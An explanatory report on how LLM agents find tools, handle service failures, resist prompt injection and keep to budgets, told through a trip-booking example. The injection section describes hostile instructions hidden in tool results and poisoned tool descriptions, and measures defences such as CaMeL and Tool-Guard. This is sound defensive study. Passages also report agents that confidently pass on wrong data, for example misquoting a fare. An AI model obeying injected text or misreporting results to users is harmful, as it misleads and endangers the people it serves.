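| search_hotels | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
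| get_saved_card | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 |

With K = 4, the planner gets the first four tools but not "get_saved_card", because the request has little in common with a description of stored payment cards. If the airline requires a card number, the planner may find the right flight but be unable to buy the ticket.

Mudunuri and colleagues tested their system with 140 requests and 121 tools. With K = 3, 97.1% of the lists contained at least one relevant tool, but on average they contained only 59.6% of the relevant tools. Raising K to 10 increased that share to 90.6%, though almost three quarters of the listed tools were then irrelevant.

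The researchers also report that retrieval cut the tokens used for tool definitions by 99.6%, whether it returned one tool or ten. If the definitions are of similar length, the saving with ten tools should be nearer 92%, which is still large, because ten of 121 tools make up about 8% of the catalogue.

### Why one relevant tool is not enough

A task that needs several tools may fail if the search misses any of them. If a search has a 95% chance of finding each of six necessary tools, independently of the others, it finds all six only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). To find all six 95% of the time, it would need about a 99.1% chance of finding each one.

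*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often real searches return every tool a request needs. One part of the study tested five search methods on ToolRet, a collection of 7,961 requests. When a request needed a single tool, the methods put it in their top ten 58% to 67% of the time. When a request needed four or more, the top ten contained all of them only 8% to 17% of the time, and 37% to 59% of them on average.

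More than half of ToolRet's requests need only one tool, so an overall score mostly reflects the easier cases. Choosing a method by that score can also be a mistake, because the best method for single-tool requests fell behind two others on requests that needed two or three tools.

### What it costs to find every tool

The main part of Zhang's study used two sets of harder requests. The first had 345 requests from AppWorld, an environment of simulated everyday apps. Each needed between 2 and 12 of 456 APIs, with a median of 6. The second had 103 tasks from MCP-Bench, which has 257 tools on real MCP servers. The table shows how often a list of up to 16 tools contained every tool a request needed.

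| Method | AppWorld | MCP-Bench | Model calls per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0 |
| Vector search (the better of two) | 6.4% | 33.0% | 0 |
| A model splits the request, then vector search for each part | 3.5% | 35.9% | 1 |
| Choose servers, then tools (MCP-Zero) | 0.0% | 24.3% | 1 |
| Follow a dependency graph (Graph-of-Skills) | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0 |
| A model browses apps and their tools (AnyTool) | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31 to 38 |
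| A retriever trained to find sets of tools (COLT) | 32.8% | 58.3% | 0 |

The two most successful methods, AnyTool and COLT, have different drawbacks. AnyTool took about five minutes per search, which would be slow for a user waiting to see flights. COLT needs no model calls when a request arrives, but Zhang first had to train it on 75 to 90 requests from the same catalogue, each labelled with the tools it needed. A new assistant may not have such data, and services keep adding and changing tools. Training on whole sets of tools also doesn't guarantee good results. A simplified version of HYSET, another trained method, completed almost none of the lists.

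AnyTool found 75.7% of the APIs needed for AppWorld requests on average, and it found every needed API for 30.1% of requests. If it had found each API independently, it would have found all the APIs for about 19% of requests that needed six (0.757⁶). The measured rate is higher because some requests needed fewer than six APIs, and its misses may also have clustered in the same requests. Multiplying the average rate therefore shows that a planner can often miss at least one API, but it doesn't accurately predict how often.

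The two methods also missed different tools. Of the APIs missing from COLT's AppWorld lists, 58% ranked between 17th and 50th, so a list of 50 would have included them. AnyTool more often found the API for the requested action but missed the ones that supplied its inputs, which was the main problem in 162 of its 241 incomplete lists. For the Lisbon trip, it might find "book_flight" and miss "get_saved_card".

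Following dependencies could fill such gaps, but only if developers document what their tools return. None of the MCP-Bench tools declared its output format, so Graph-of-Skills couldn't automatically match each tool's output to the inputs other tools need and had to rely on a language model's guesses.

Zhang then had an agent attempt 60 AppWorld tasks with COLT's lists. It succeeded on all 21 tasks with a complete list and on two of the 39 with an incomplete one. Given exactly the right APIs for those 39 tasks, it succeeded on 26 and failed on 13, so missing tools caused most of the failures.

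The test is stricter than everyday use because the agent couldn't search again when it noticed a tool was missing. Zhang used DeepSeek-V3.2 wherever a method needed a language model, and stronger models might browse a catalogue more successfully. The vector searches used small embedding models, so better ones could raise those scores too.

These catalogues fit in the model's context window, so retrieval wasn't strictly necessary. AppWorld's APIs take up about 65,000 tokens and MCP-Bench's tools about 59,000. But an agent that included all of AppWorld's definitions in each of 20 model calls would process about 1.3 million tokens of definitions, while one AnyTool search used about 100,000 tokens. Including every tool definition in the prompt makes more sense for short tasks and small catalogues.

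Partee and colleagues report much better results for the search system that their company, Arcade.dev, runs on its platform of 8,200 tools. In tests with the coding agent Codex, the system's first recommendation covered every necessary tool in 93% of sessions. Compared with a fixed list of 100 tools, the system reduced input tokens by 17% with Codex and 40% with Claude Code, with no change in task completion. But Arcade.dev was testing its own product on different tasks, so the result doesn't show that the system would reach 93% on AppWorld.

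### Choosing from a short list

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests how models perform when the right tools are already on their list. Its 1,000 human-written tasks use 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Each task gives the model about 15 tools on average, of which about four are necessary and the rest are plausible distractors. The request never names a tool, and 98.6% of tasks need more than one server.

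A language model checks each final answer against a list of facts it should contain, scoring each fact 1, 0.5 or 0. An answer passes if its average score is at least 0.75. In one task, the user wants a paper's abstract and details of their own most successful advertising campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in a store of construction-company data and reported that it wasn't there. Its answer scored 2 out of 5, an average of 0.4, and failed. GPT-5 found the campaign in the user's Notion database and passed.

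Muse Spark 1.1 leads the leaderboard of Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The margins of error are about two points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Older published scores aren't comparable, because in April 2026 Scale AI changed the judge and the limit on tool calls and began retrying calls after temporary errors. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 62.3% under the old method and 69.8% under the new one.

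Bandi and colleagues used an automated system to assign a main cause to each of roughly 6,900 failures by 20 earlier models.

| Main cause | Share of failures | Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Stops too early | 18.7% | Finds a flight but never checks for clashing events |
| Misunderstands the task | 15.1% | Looks up a different client's meeting |
| Combines results wrongly | 12.0% | Gives one flight's price with another's departure time |
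| Uses no tools | 10.5% | Estimates the fare from memory |
| Doesn't recover from an error | 10.3% | Gives up when the flight search times out |
| Picks the wrong tool | 9.0% | Searches for trains instead of flights |
| Misreads a result | 7.6% | Takes a departure time for an arrival time |
| Sends faulty arguments | 6.9% | Writes "Thursday" where the tool needs a date |
| Other | 9.9% | Invents a hotel |

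Choosing the wrong tool caused few failures overall, and only 1.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Some models made the more basic mistake of calling no tools at all. o3 Pro did this in 40.1% of its failures, even though every task required outside information.

High scores on MCP-Atlas don't show that an assistant can find the right tools among thousands, because the list it gets for each task already includes them. The pass mark also allows serious mistakes. An answer with the right flight, date and hotel but the wrong price would score 3 out of 4 and pass.

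*MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) also gives models short lists of tools that include distractors, but it scores their tool calls instead of their answers. It has 178 tasks and simulated versions of real MCP tools, and each list in the main test has 20 tools. A task counts as finished only if the model's calls match a single reference solution. A stricter score also requires the model to make the calls in the right order and to make independent calls at the same time.

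The published results cover models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 71.6 out of 100 for finishing tasks and 57.7 on the stricter score. It finished 96.7% of everyday tasks that needed one tool and 67.5% of those that needed several calls, some in parallel and some in sequence. On professional tasks, such as academic research, the figures were 90.0% and 40.3%.

The stricter score shows that two models made opposite errors in timing their calls. GPT-5 finished 73.8% of the everyday tasks with two independent calls but scored zero for efficiency, because it always made the calls one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make calls together even when one should have come first, and its score on everyday tasks with two successive calls fell from 86.3% to 51.3%. GPT-5's error would make a user wait longer for flight and hotel prices. Claude's is riskier, because a flight search that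 starts before the calendar returns the meeting time must rely on a guessed arrival time.

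## What goes wrong when a plan relies on outside services and their data?

Outside services can fail partway through a plan, and the text they return can change what the planner does next. In tests published in 2026, agents noticed most failures that came with an error message but often accepted wrong data that looked normal. The strictest defence against hostile text also kept agents from finishing tasks that needed a change of plan.

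### How services fail

Airlines and hotels run their own software, and an assistant can't control when it changes or stops working. The table lists six common kinds of failure.

| Failure | Lisbon example | What the planner receives | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired permission | The connection to the user's calendar has lapsed | An error | Ask the user to reconnect it |
| Rate limit | The flight service accepts only ten searches a minute | An error | Wait, then try again |
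| Changed schema | "arrive_before" is now called "latest_arrival" | An error, or flights at any time of day | Read the tool's description again |
| Stale price | A €440 fare now costs €510 | A valid but outdated price | Fetch the price again just before buying |
| Partial result | The search covers only one airline | A list that looks complete | Check how many results there should be |
| Timeout | The hotel doesn't reply to a booking | Nothing | Find out whether the booking exists |

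Retrying works well for temporary faults. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of failing, three attempts will all fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). But retrying can't fix a lasting fault. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) puts a suspended account in this category and a brief timeout among the faults that a retry can fix.

A permission can expire between planning and acting, so the harness should check it just before each call. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested a harness that let calls through even when their authorisation was invalid, and it carried out all 100 unauthorised actions. A version that checked authorisation first blocked all 100 and ran just as fast.

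In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) searched 57,240 GitHub discussions about MCP servers to find out which failures are common. Of the failures they could fully classify, 71% produced an explicit error, 19% returned wrong or malformed data without an error message, and 10% involved a late or missing reply. Developers mostly report faults that persist, so brief failures are probably more common in practice than these figures suggest.

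### Errors that agents notice and errors they miss

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 simulated tasks, including travel booking and share trading. In most of the 1,920 runs, a program between the agent and its tools was set to cause a single fault. One kind of fault was a wrong value in the right format, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

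| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Tool no longer available | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

When agents ran the same task twice without faults, both runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, losing a tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery.

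The 60.4% for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks, because it measures what the agent did, not what it told the user. If an assistant misquotes a €440 fare as €290 but books the flight the user wanted, the final state is correct, but the user is still misinformed about the price.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, recovered from faulty results about as often as ordinary models from the same families. They treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Telling two models to check every result made no measurable difference. Some agents may have noticed a fault without mentioning it, which the judge would have counted as a miss.

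*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 400 tasks with simulated tools. Each fault was either an error message or wrong data, and either temporary or lasting. In half of the tests with faults, the prompt included a warning that tools might fail and advice on how to recover. The table shows task success for two of the models, without and then with the warning. The last column gives the average recovery rate of all nine models with the warning. An agent counted as recovering if it retried successfully, found another way to complete the task, or stopped when there was no other way.

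| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 71.3% | |
| Error message, temporary | 49.0% → 75.5% | 59.8% → 65.3% | 81.4% |
| Error message, lasting | 27.0% → 39.5% | 30.0% → 42.5% | 38.1% |
| Wrong data, temporary | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 27.7% |
| Wrong data, lasting | 6.0% → 25.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% | 17.6% |

Wrong data caused far more failures than error messages did. The Agent Planning Benchmark's broken tools all returned errors, so its results don't cover tools that return wrong data.

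The warning helped here, though Kraishan's instruction had not, perhaps because the warning included recovery strategies as well as a reason for suspicion. Some of the wrong data may also have been easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a negative stock count, which is more obviously wrong than a fare that is a third too low.

Larger models don't necessarily handle faults in outside services better. Iannillo and colleagues ran two sizes of the open model gpt-oss with faults in roughly the proportions they had found on GitHub. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and both models lost about the same share of their scores. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because about 91% of the faults were permanent and agents often had no way to get the data. But at least 88% of runs still finished in every combination of model and agent software, so finishing was weak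 evidence of a good result.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found the same pattern with five agents, which passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios. When the agents failed, they usually used wrong data confidently rather than crashing. Incomplete data can also mislead an agent. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes scientific tools that return valid but limited responses, which an agent may treat as sufficient evidence for a claim. In the Lisbon example, an agent that searched only one airline could state that no flight costs less than €440.

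Kraishan recommends checking values as they enter the agent's context. A harness can check that a fare is positive and in euros, but an incorrect fare of €290 would pass both tests. Catching that mistake takes a second source or a fresh quote from the airline.

### The hotel booking that timed out

Suppose the assistant has bought a non-refundable flight for €440 and then tries to book a hotel room for €140. Thirty seconds later, it has received no reply. The hotel may not have received the request, or it may have booked the room and sent a reply that never arrived.

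Trofimov and Novikov (2026) explain in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that the assistant can't safely guess because each obvious next step is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

| Next step | If the hotel booked the room | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | Two rooms, for a total of €720 | One room, as intended |
| Assume success | One room, as intended | No room on arrival |
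| Cancel | No room, so the assistant must book again | Nothing to cancel, and a delayed request may still create a booking |
| Give up on the trip | A room the user doesn't need | A flight the user can't get refunded |

Cancelling without knowing whether the request went through can be even worse with payments, because the assistant might refund money that nobody paid. Waiting avoids a wrong action but leaves the trip unfinished. To resolve the uncertainty, the assistant needs the hotel's service to provide something like a way to look up the booking or repeat the request safely.

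### Repeating a request safely

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a meeting's start time to 15:00 is idempotent, but booking a room normally isn't. An idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action, makes the booking safe to repeat:

1. The harness creates a key for the hotel booking and saves it before making the call.
2. It sends the key along with the booking details.
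3. The hotel's service stores the key with the result.
4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the same request again with the same key.
5. If the service already has that key, it returns the original result. Otherwise, it makes the booking.

The call might look like this:

```
{"tool": "book_hotel",
 "arguments": {"room_id": "R-204", "nights": 1,
               "idempotency_key": "lisbon-hotel-7f3a"}}
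```

Every attempt at the same booking has to use the same key. If the planner wrote a new plan after the timeout and the harness attached a new key, the hotel's service would treat the request as a second booking. The method also fails if the service ignores the key.

Xu tested these safeguards by replaying 96 saved model responses through several versions of a harness while causing crashes and repeated requests. The actions changed records in a simulated system for alerts and support tickets. In 200 matched trials, each simpler harness repeated an action 117 times, while the full version, which used idempotency keys and kept a lasting record of its actions, never repeated one.

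In a follow-up with lost or delayed replies, the simpler harnesses repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the system accepted the change only from a particular starting state, so it rejected the second request. A hotel could similarly refuse a second booking for the same guest and night.

A harness can prevent duplicate actions and still be unable to determine whether an action succeeded. Xu also tested a version that kept the keys and the record but didn't check the outcome with the outside system after a crash. It made no duplicates, but after each of 100 crashes it couldn't determine whether the action had succeeded. An assistant in that position wouldn't book two rooms, but it couldn't tell the user whether they had one.

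The full harness handled 42 actions per second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest one. That difference matters to a company running thousands of agents, but not to someone booking one trip. The experiment repeated only 24 cases many times on one simulated system, so the counts don't predict failure rates with real hotels.

MCP gives planners little help with this. It lets a developer mark a tool as safe to repeat, but Trofimov and Novikov found no standard annotation for an idempotency key, a status check or a cancellation method. Of the 98,291 tools they examined on public MCP servers, about 26% had no annotations. The share was 47% when one publisher, which supplied almost half of the tools, was excluded. Developers therefore have to find out how each booking service handles repeated requests.

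### Undoing steps and putting them in order

If a hotel turns out to be full, the assistant may have to undo earlier steps by taking compensating actions, such as cancelling a room or moving a meeting back. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described plans that use compensating actions in a 1987 database paper and called them sagas. When a step fails, the system normally runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

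Compensation doesn't always restore the original situation. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent finds that the flight and hotel it has booked exceed the budget. It cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. Other people may also have responded to a change before the assistant reverses it. If the assistant moves a meeting from Thursday and a colleague fills the free slot, moving the meeting back creates a new clash.

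The order of the steps determines how much the user can lose. Suppose each booking has a 5% chance of failing, with no alternative within the budget, and the assistant can cancel the hotel for free. If the assistant buys the €440 flight first, the user loses an average of 0.05 × €440 = €22 to hotel failures. Booking the hotel first reduces this loss to zero, because the assistant can cancel the room if the flight booking fails.

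A safer plan for Lisbon would therefore run in this order:

1. Read the calendar, look up fares and rooms, and check when colleagues are free.
2. Book a room with free cancellation, or place a temporary hold on the flight if the airline offers one.
3. Fetch the flight price again, check the total and get any approval the user requires.
4. Buy the non-refundable flight.
5. Move the clashing meetings and notify the people involved.

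If a meeting might be impossible to move, the assistant could do the last step before the purchase. This would avoid risking the €440, but the assistant might rearrange colleagues' days for a trip that doesn't happen.

Putting the steps in the right order can't solve the problem when two of them are irreversible. If the flight and the hotel are both non-refundable, the assistant has to buy one before it knows whether it can get the other. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that only the services can remove this risk, for example by letting the assistant reserve both and then confirm them together.

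### How outside text can change a plan

A service can also work correctly but return text containing instructions that somebody wrote to mislead the assistant, an attack called prompt injection. A step-wise planner reads tool results together with the user's request, so it has to judge which parts are instructions and which are only data. If it treats a sentence in a hotel review as an instruction, it may call a tool the user never asked for, or call the right tool with an argument the attacker chose.

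The assistant has to follow some outside instructions to do its job. A hotel's website may require guests to log in before paying, and an airline may ask for a code it has sent by email.

Tool descriptions carry a similar risk. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied descriptions that an attacker had altered to influence the use of other tools. The planner reads these descriptions at every step, so an altered one can affect the plan even if the planner never calls that tool. For example, text added to a currency converter's description might affect how the assistant uses email.

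### Writing the plan before reading outside text

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
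3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, a "quarantined" model with no access to tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels of the arguments and allows or blocks the call.

Part of a plan for the Lisbon trip might look like this, where "extract" runs the quarantined model:

```
meeting = find_events(date="2026-12-10", text="Lisbon")[0]
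address = extract("street address", meeting.notes)
hotels  = search_hotels(near=address)
```

If the meeting's notes contain a hidden instruction to send an email, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send email. The program doesn't change. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return a false address, so CaMeL also needs the labels. For instance, a policy could use them to block a payment to an account number that came from an email. But a false address in an ordinary hotel search might pass every policy, and the traveller could end up on the wrong side of Lisbon.

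*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the CaMeL defence stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks, with little loss of task performance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but also found that it reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

### Isolated planning

Writing the plan early doesn't protect against poisoned tool descriptions, because the planner has to read them to write the plan. Tool-Guard (Shi and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this by separating the tools' descriptions from one another instead of fixing the plan in advance.

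With Tool-Guard, the planner at first sees all the tools. Before each call runs, Tool-Guard checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps taken so far. It also checks whether the call's arguments come from the request or from earlier results. Neither check uses the tool descriptions. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard blocks it and moves that tool to a separate list. From then on, the planner considers the two lists separately and proposes a next step from each, and Tool-Guard picks one.

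Suppose the currency converter's description leads the planner to propose sending an email unrelated to the trip. Tool-Guard blocks the email and moves the email tool to the separate list. The planner can still use email to reschedule a meeting, but it no longer sees the converter's description when it considers doing so.

Shi and colleagues poisoned about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded in 10.3% of tasks without a defence and 0.8% on average with Tool-Guard. The defended agent completed 65.7% of tasks when there was no attack and 56.6% during one. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

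The checks provided most of the security, and the separation helped the agent complete more tasks. With GPT-4o, the full system completed 72.2% of tasks when there was no attack and 58.8% during one. An agent with only the checks completed 55.7% and 26.8%. The attack success rate was 2.1% for both systems. Without separation, the planner probably kept reading the poisoned description and proposing calls that the checks then blocked.

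Tool-Guard gives weaker protection against hostile tool results. It accepts arguments that come from earlier results, so an account number from a misleading message could pass its check. CaMeL would still have a label showing where the number came from.

### Resisting hostile text or adapting to honest surprises

A plan fixed in advance resists hostile text, but it can't adapt if the hotel is full or the client has moved the meeting. The planner would have to read outside text to learn of these changes, and CaMeL gets its security by keeping the planner from reading that text.

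AgentDojo hardly tests this conflict, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks, each of which requires a change of plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from outside. The table shows the results for GPT-4o with some of the defences tested.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
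|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so the model can recognise it | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Discards results that look like attacks | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Uses another filter of the same kind | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks any departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and tracks data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

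CaMeL also scored zero in all three columns with the other three models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score means little, since an assistant that did nothing would get the same result. PIGuard mostly failed because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. DRIFT allowed some changes of plan and blocked nearly all attacks, but completed only a little over half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

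A fixed plan can handle only situations that were foreseen when it was written, and adding a branch for each one quickly makes the plan large. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

A small change to a service can break a fixed plan. CaMeL's planner writes the code that reads a tool's result before seeing any results, so it needs to know the result's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that researchers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions in two benchmarks before CaMeL worked reasonably well. If a hotel booking service renames its "price" field to "total_price", an ordinary agent can read the new name and carry on, but CaMeL's program may stop.

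The security figures probably overstate how well most defences work, because AgentDyn used a fixed, well-known attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that adapt to the defence. With one small model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks are a greater concern for filters, which have to recognise hostile text, than for CaMeL, which restricts what such text can do.

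An assistant can let outside text influence some decisions more than others. For the Lisbon trip, it could choose a flight based on fares and timetables but let only the user add a new payee or a new kind of action. If the hotel were full, the assistant could search for another within the same limits. If a website contained a request that the plan didn't cover, the assistant could show it to the user. AgentDyn didn't test showing such requests to the user, because Li and colleagues instructed the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation.

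## Can a planner stay within limits on money, time and computing?

A harness can keep a planner within a limit by blocking any call that would exceed it. Using the budget well is harder. In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents often missed the cheapest plan, hardly adjusted their choice of tools to the budget, and kept working on tasks they were unlikely to finish.

### What the model consumes and what its actions commit

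*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, which the model uses up by reading and writing, from its external budget, which its actions commit. Tokens are internal, while fees and purchases are external. Time can be internal, like the minutes a model spends reasoning, or external, like the weeks a supplier takes to deliver.

For the Lisbon trip, the limits might be:

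| Resource | What uses it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The model's reading and writing | 300,000 |
| Time | The model's work and the wait for tools | 10 minutes |
| Search fees | Calls to paid data services | €0.50 |
| Trip cost | The flight and hotel bookings | €600 |

Each resource needs its own limit because unused tokens can't pay for a hotel. The planner's problem is then to choose the workflow w that

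maximises P(success | w)
subject to cost_j(w) ≤ B_j for every resource j

where B_j is the limit on resource j. Some changes to a plan help with only one limit. Running two searches in parallel saves time, for example, but not tokens or fees.

The planner doesn't know in advance how much money, time or computing most steps will use, since a search, for example, may fail and need repeating. A limit on average spending would allow some tasks to exceed it as long as others stayed below it. A user who says "under €600" means a hard limit, which applies to every task.

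### Trying the cheap search first

Suppose a basic fare search costs €0.02 and finds a suitable flight 70% of the time. A premium search costs €0.10 and succeeds 95% of the time. The planner tries the basic search and pays for the premium one only if the first fails:

average cost = 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.10 = €0.05
P(success) = 1 − 0.30 × 0.05 = 98.5%

Going straight to the premium search would cost twice as much on average and succeed less often.

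This result depends on two assumptions. One is that the searches fail independently. If both services get their fares from the same source, they may fail on the same requests. If the premium search succeeded on only 60% of the requests that the basic one failed on, the overall success rate would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 88%.

The other assumption is that the planner detects when the basic search fails. A search that returns outdated fares looks like a success. If the planner detects a share q of the failures, the average cost is 0.02 + 0.30 × q × 0.10 and the success rate is 0.70 + 0.30 × q × 0.95.

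| Strategy | Average cost | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic first, all failures noticed | €0.050 | 98.5% |
| Basic first, 59% noticed | €0.038 | 86.8% |
| Basic first, none noticed | €0.020 | 70.0% |
| Premium only | €0.100 | 95.0% |

The 59% is roughly how often the agents in Kraishan's fault tests treated a wrong value as a problem. The planner would have to notice about 88% of the failures to succeed more often than the premium search alone. The average cost falls as the planner misses more failures, so a developer who looked only at the bill might think it was improving.

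A hard limit can also change the best order. Trying both searches costs €0.12, so with a limit of €0.11, a planner that starts with the basic search can't afford the premium one afterwards. It should therefore start with the premium search.

### Finding the cheapest plan

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the cheapest sequence of tools for a task. The benchmark has 381 test requests about travel, such as choosing a hotel or a restaurant. Each request takes a fixed series of steps, and each step has a basic tool with a random price between 15 and 25 units. Combined tools cover several consecutive steps, and each costs slightly more or less than the basic tools it replaces.

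Suppose the basic tools for a three-step task cost 20, 18 and 22 units, a tool that does the first two steps costs 35, and a tool that does the last two costs 43. Using only the basic tools costs 60, combining the first two steps costs 57, and combining the last two costs 63, so the cheapest path combines the first two. If there is a combined tool for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, a five-step task has 15 possible paths and an eight-step task has 127.

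| Model | Correct answer, 5 steps | Cheapest path, 5 steps | Cheapest path, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% | |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% | |

All five models gave the correct answer in more than 90% of the five-step tasks, but they differed greatly in how often they took the cheapest path. A simple rule of picking the lowest average price at each step found the cheapest path 10.8% of the time, and GPT-4o did little better.

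The score treats a path that costs one unit too much the same as one that costs 30 too much. Models did better when the researchers made the price differences larger, so many of the wrong choices were probably close to the cheapest. Models that wrote out more of the possible paths before choosing also tended to do better. An ordinary shortest-path program can compare all 127 paths almost instantly, so a harness with access to the prices could do this part of the planning.

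Models found the cheapest path less often when prices changed during a task. GPT-5's rate fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest setting with price changes, GPT-5 found the cheapest path only 34.9% of the time. Removing a tool the agent had planned to use altered the best path more than a price change did, but lowered these two models' scores by only about 5 to 10 points. The agents received a message when a tool became unavailable but not when prices changed, so they probably had trouble partly because they didn't notice the new prices. A harness could help by telling the planner whenever a price changes.

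These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle longer paths better.

### Hard budgets for paid tools

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, studied agents with a hard spending limit. They set a budget of 50 units for each of 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench with more stable tools. The agent could choose from 20 tools with random prices between 5 and 50 units per call, so the budget often covered only two or three calls.

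Their system, INTENT, checks each call before the agent pays for it:

1. A model trained on records of past tool use simulates the rest of the agent's plan, assuming that every call does what the agent wants.
2. For each call k in that plan, the model estimates the probability ρ_k that the real call would do so.
3. INTENT divides the call's price c_k by this probability. If an agent repeats a call until it works, and each attempt succeeds with probability ρ_k, it needs 1/ρ_k attempts on average.
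4. INTENT allows the call if the agent can afford it now and γ × Σ (c_k / ρ_k) is within the remaining budget. A higher γ makes the system more cautious.
5. Otherwise, it blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan, so that the agent can look for a cheaper one.

Suppose the Lisbon assistant has €0.50 left for search fees and plans three searches at €0.10 each, with success probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80%. The list price is €0.30, but dividing each fee by its success probability gives an expected cost of 0.11 + 0.20 + 0.125, or about €0.44. INTENT would allow the first search with γ = 1 but block it with γ = 1.2, which raises the estimate to €0.52.

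| Set-up | Solved, GPT-4.1 mini | Over budget, GPT-4.1 mini | Solved, GPT-5 nano | Over budget, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 19.1% | 65.5% | 18.1% | 75.3% |
| Prices and spending shown | 30.9% | 32.8% | 48.5% | 12.4% |
| Overspending blocked (DFSDT) | 44.9% | 0% | 57.2% | 0% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |

Telling the agent about prices and its spending helped, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent in almost a third of tasks. DFSDT, a search method that abandons any path that would exceed the budget, prevented overspending and solved more tasks. INTENT solved even more, probably because it warned the agent when an early purchase would make the rest of the plan unaffordable.

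INTENT uses extra computation to save money on tool fees. It used about three times as many tokens as just showing the prices, so it makes sense when those fees are large compared with the cost of tokens. The check might cost more than a €0.02 fare search.

Both models are small, and the random prices make the problem somewhat artificial, since expensive real data services are often better than cheap ones. The retry formula also doesn't work for lasting faults, which retrying can't fix.

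### Does the budget affect which tools an agent chooses?

An agent can stay within its budget without considering it, for example by giving up early. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether agents use an expensive tool only when they need it. Its 304 tasks come from three existing question sets. A local keyword search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a "deep research" tool 260.

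The benchmark defines the value of a run with total cost C and budget B as:

- R − λC, if the answer is right and C ≤ B
- −λC, if the answer is wrong and C ≤ B
- −∞, if C > B

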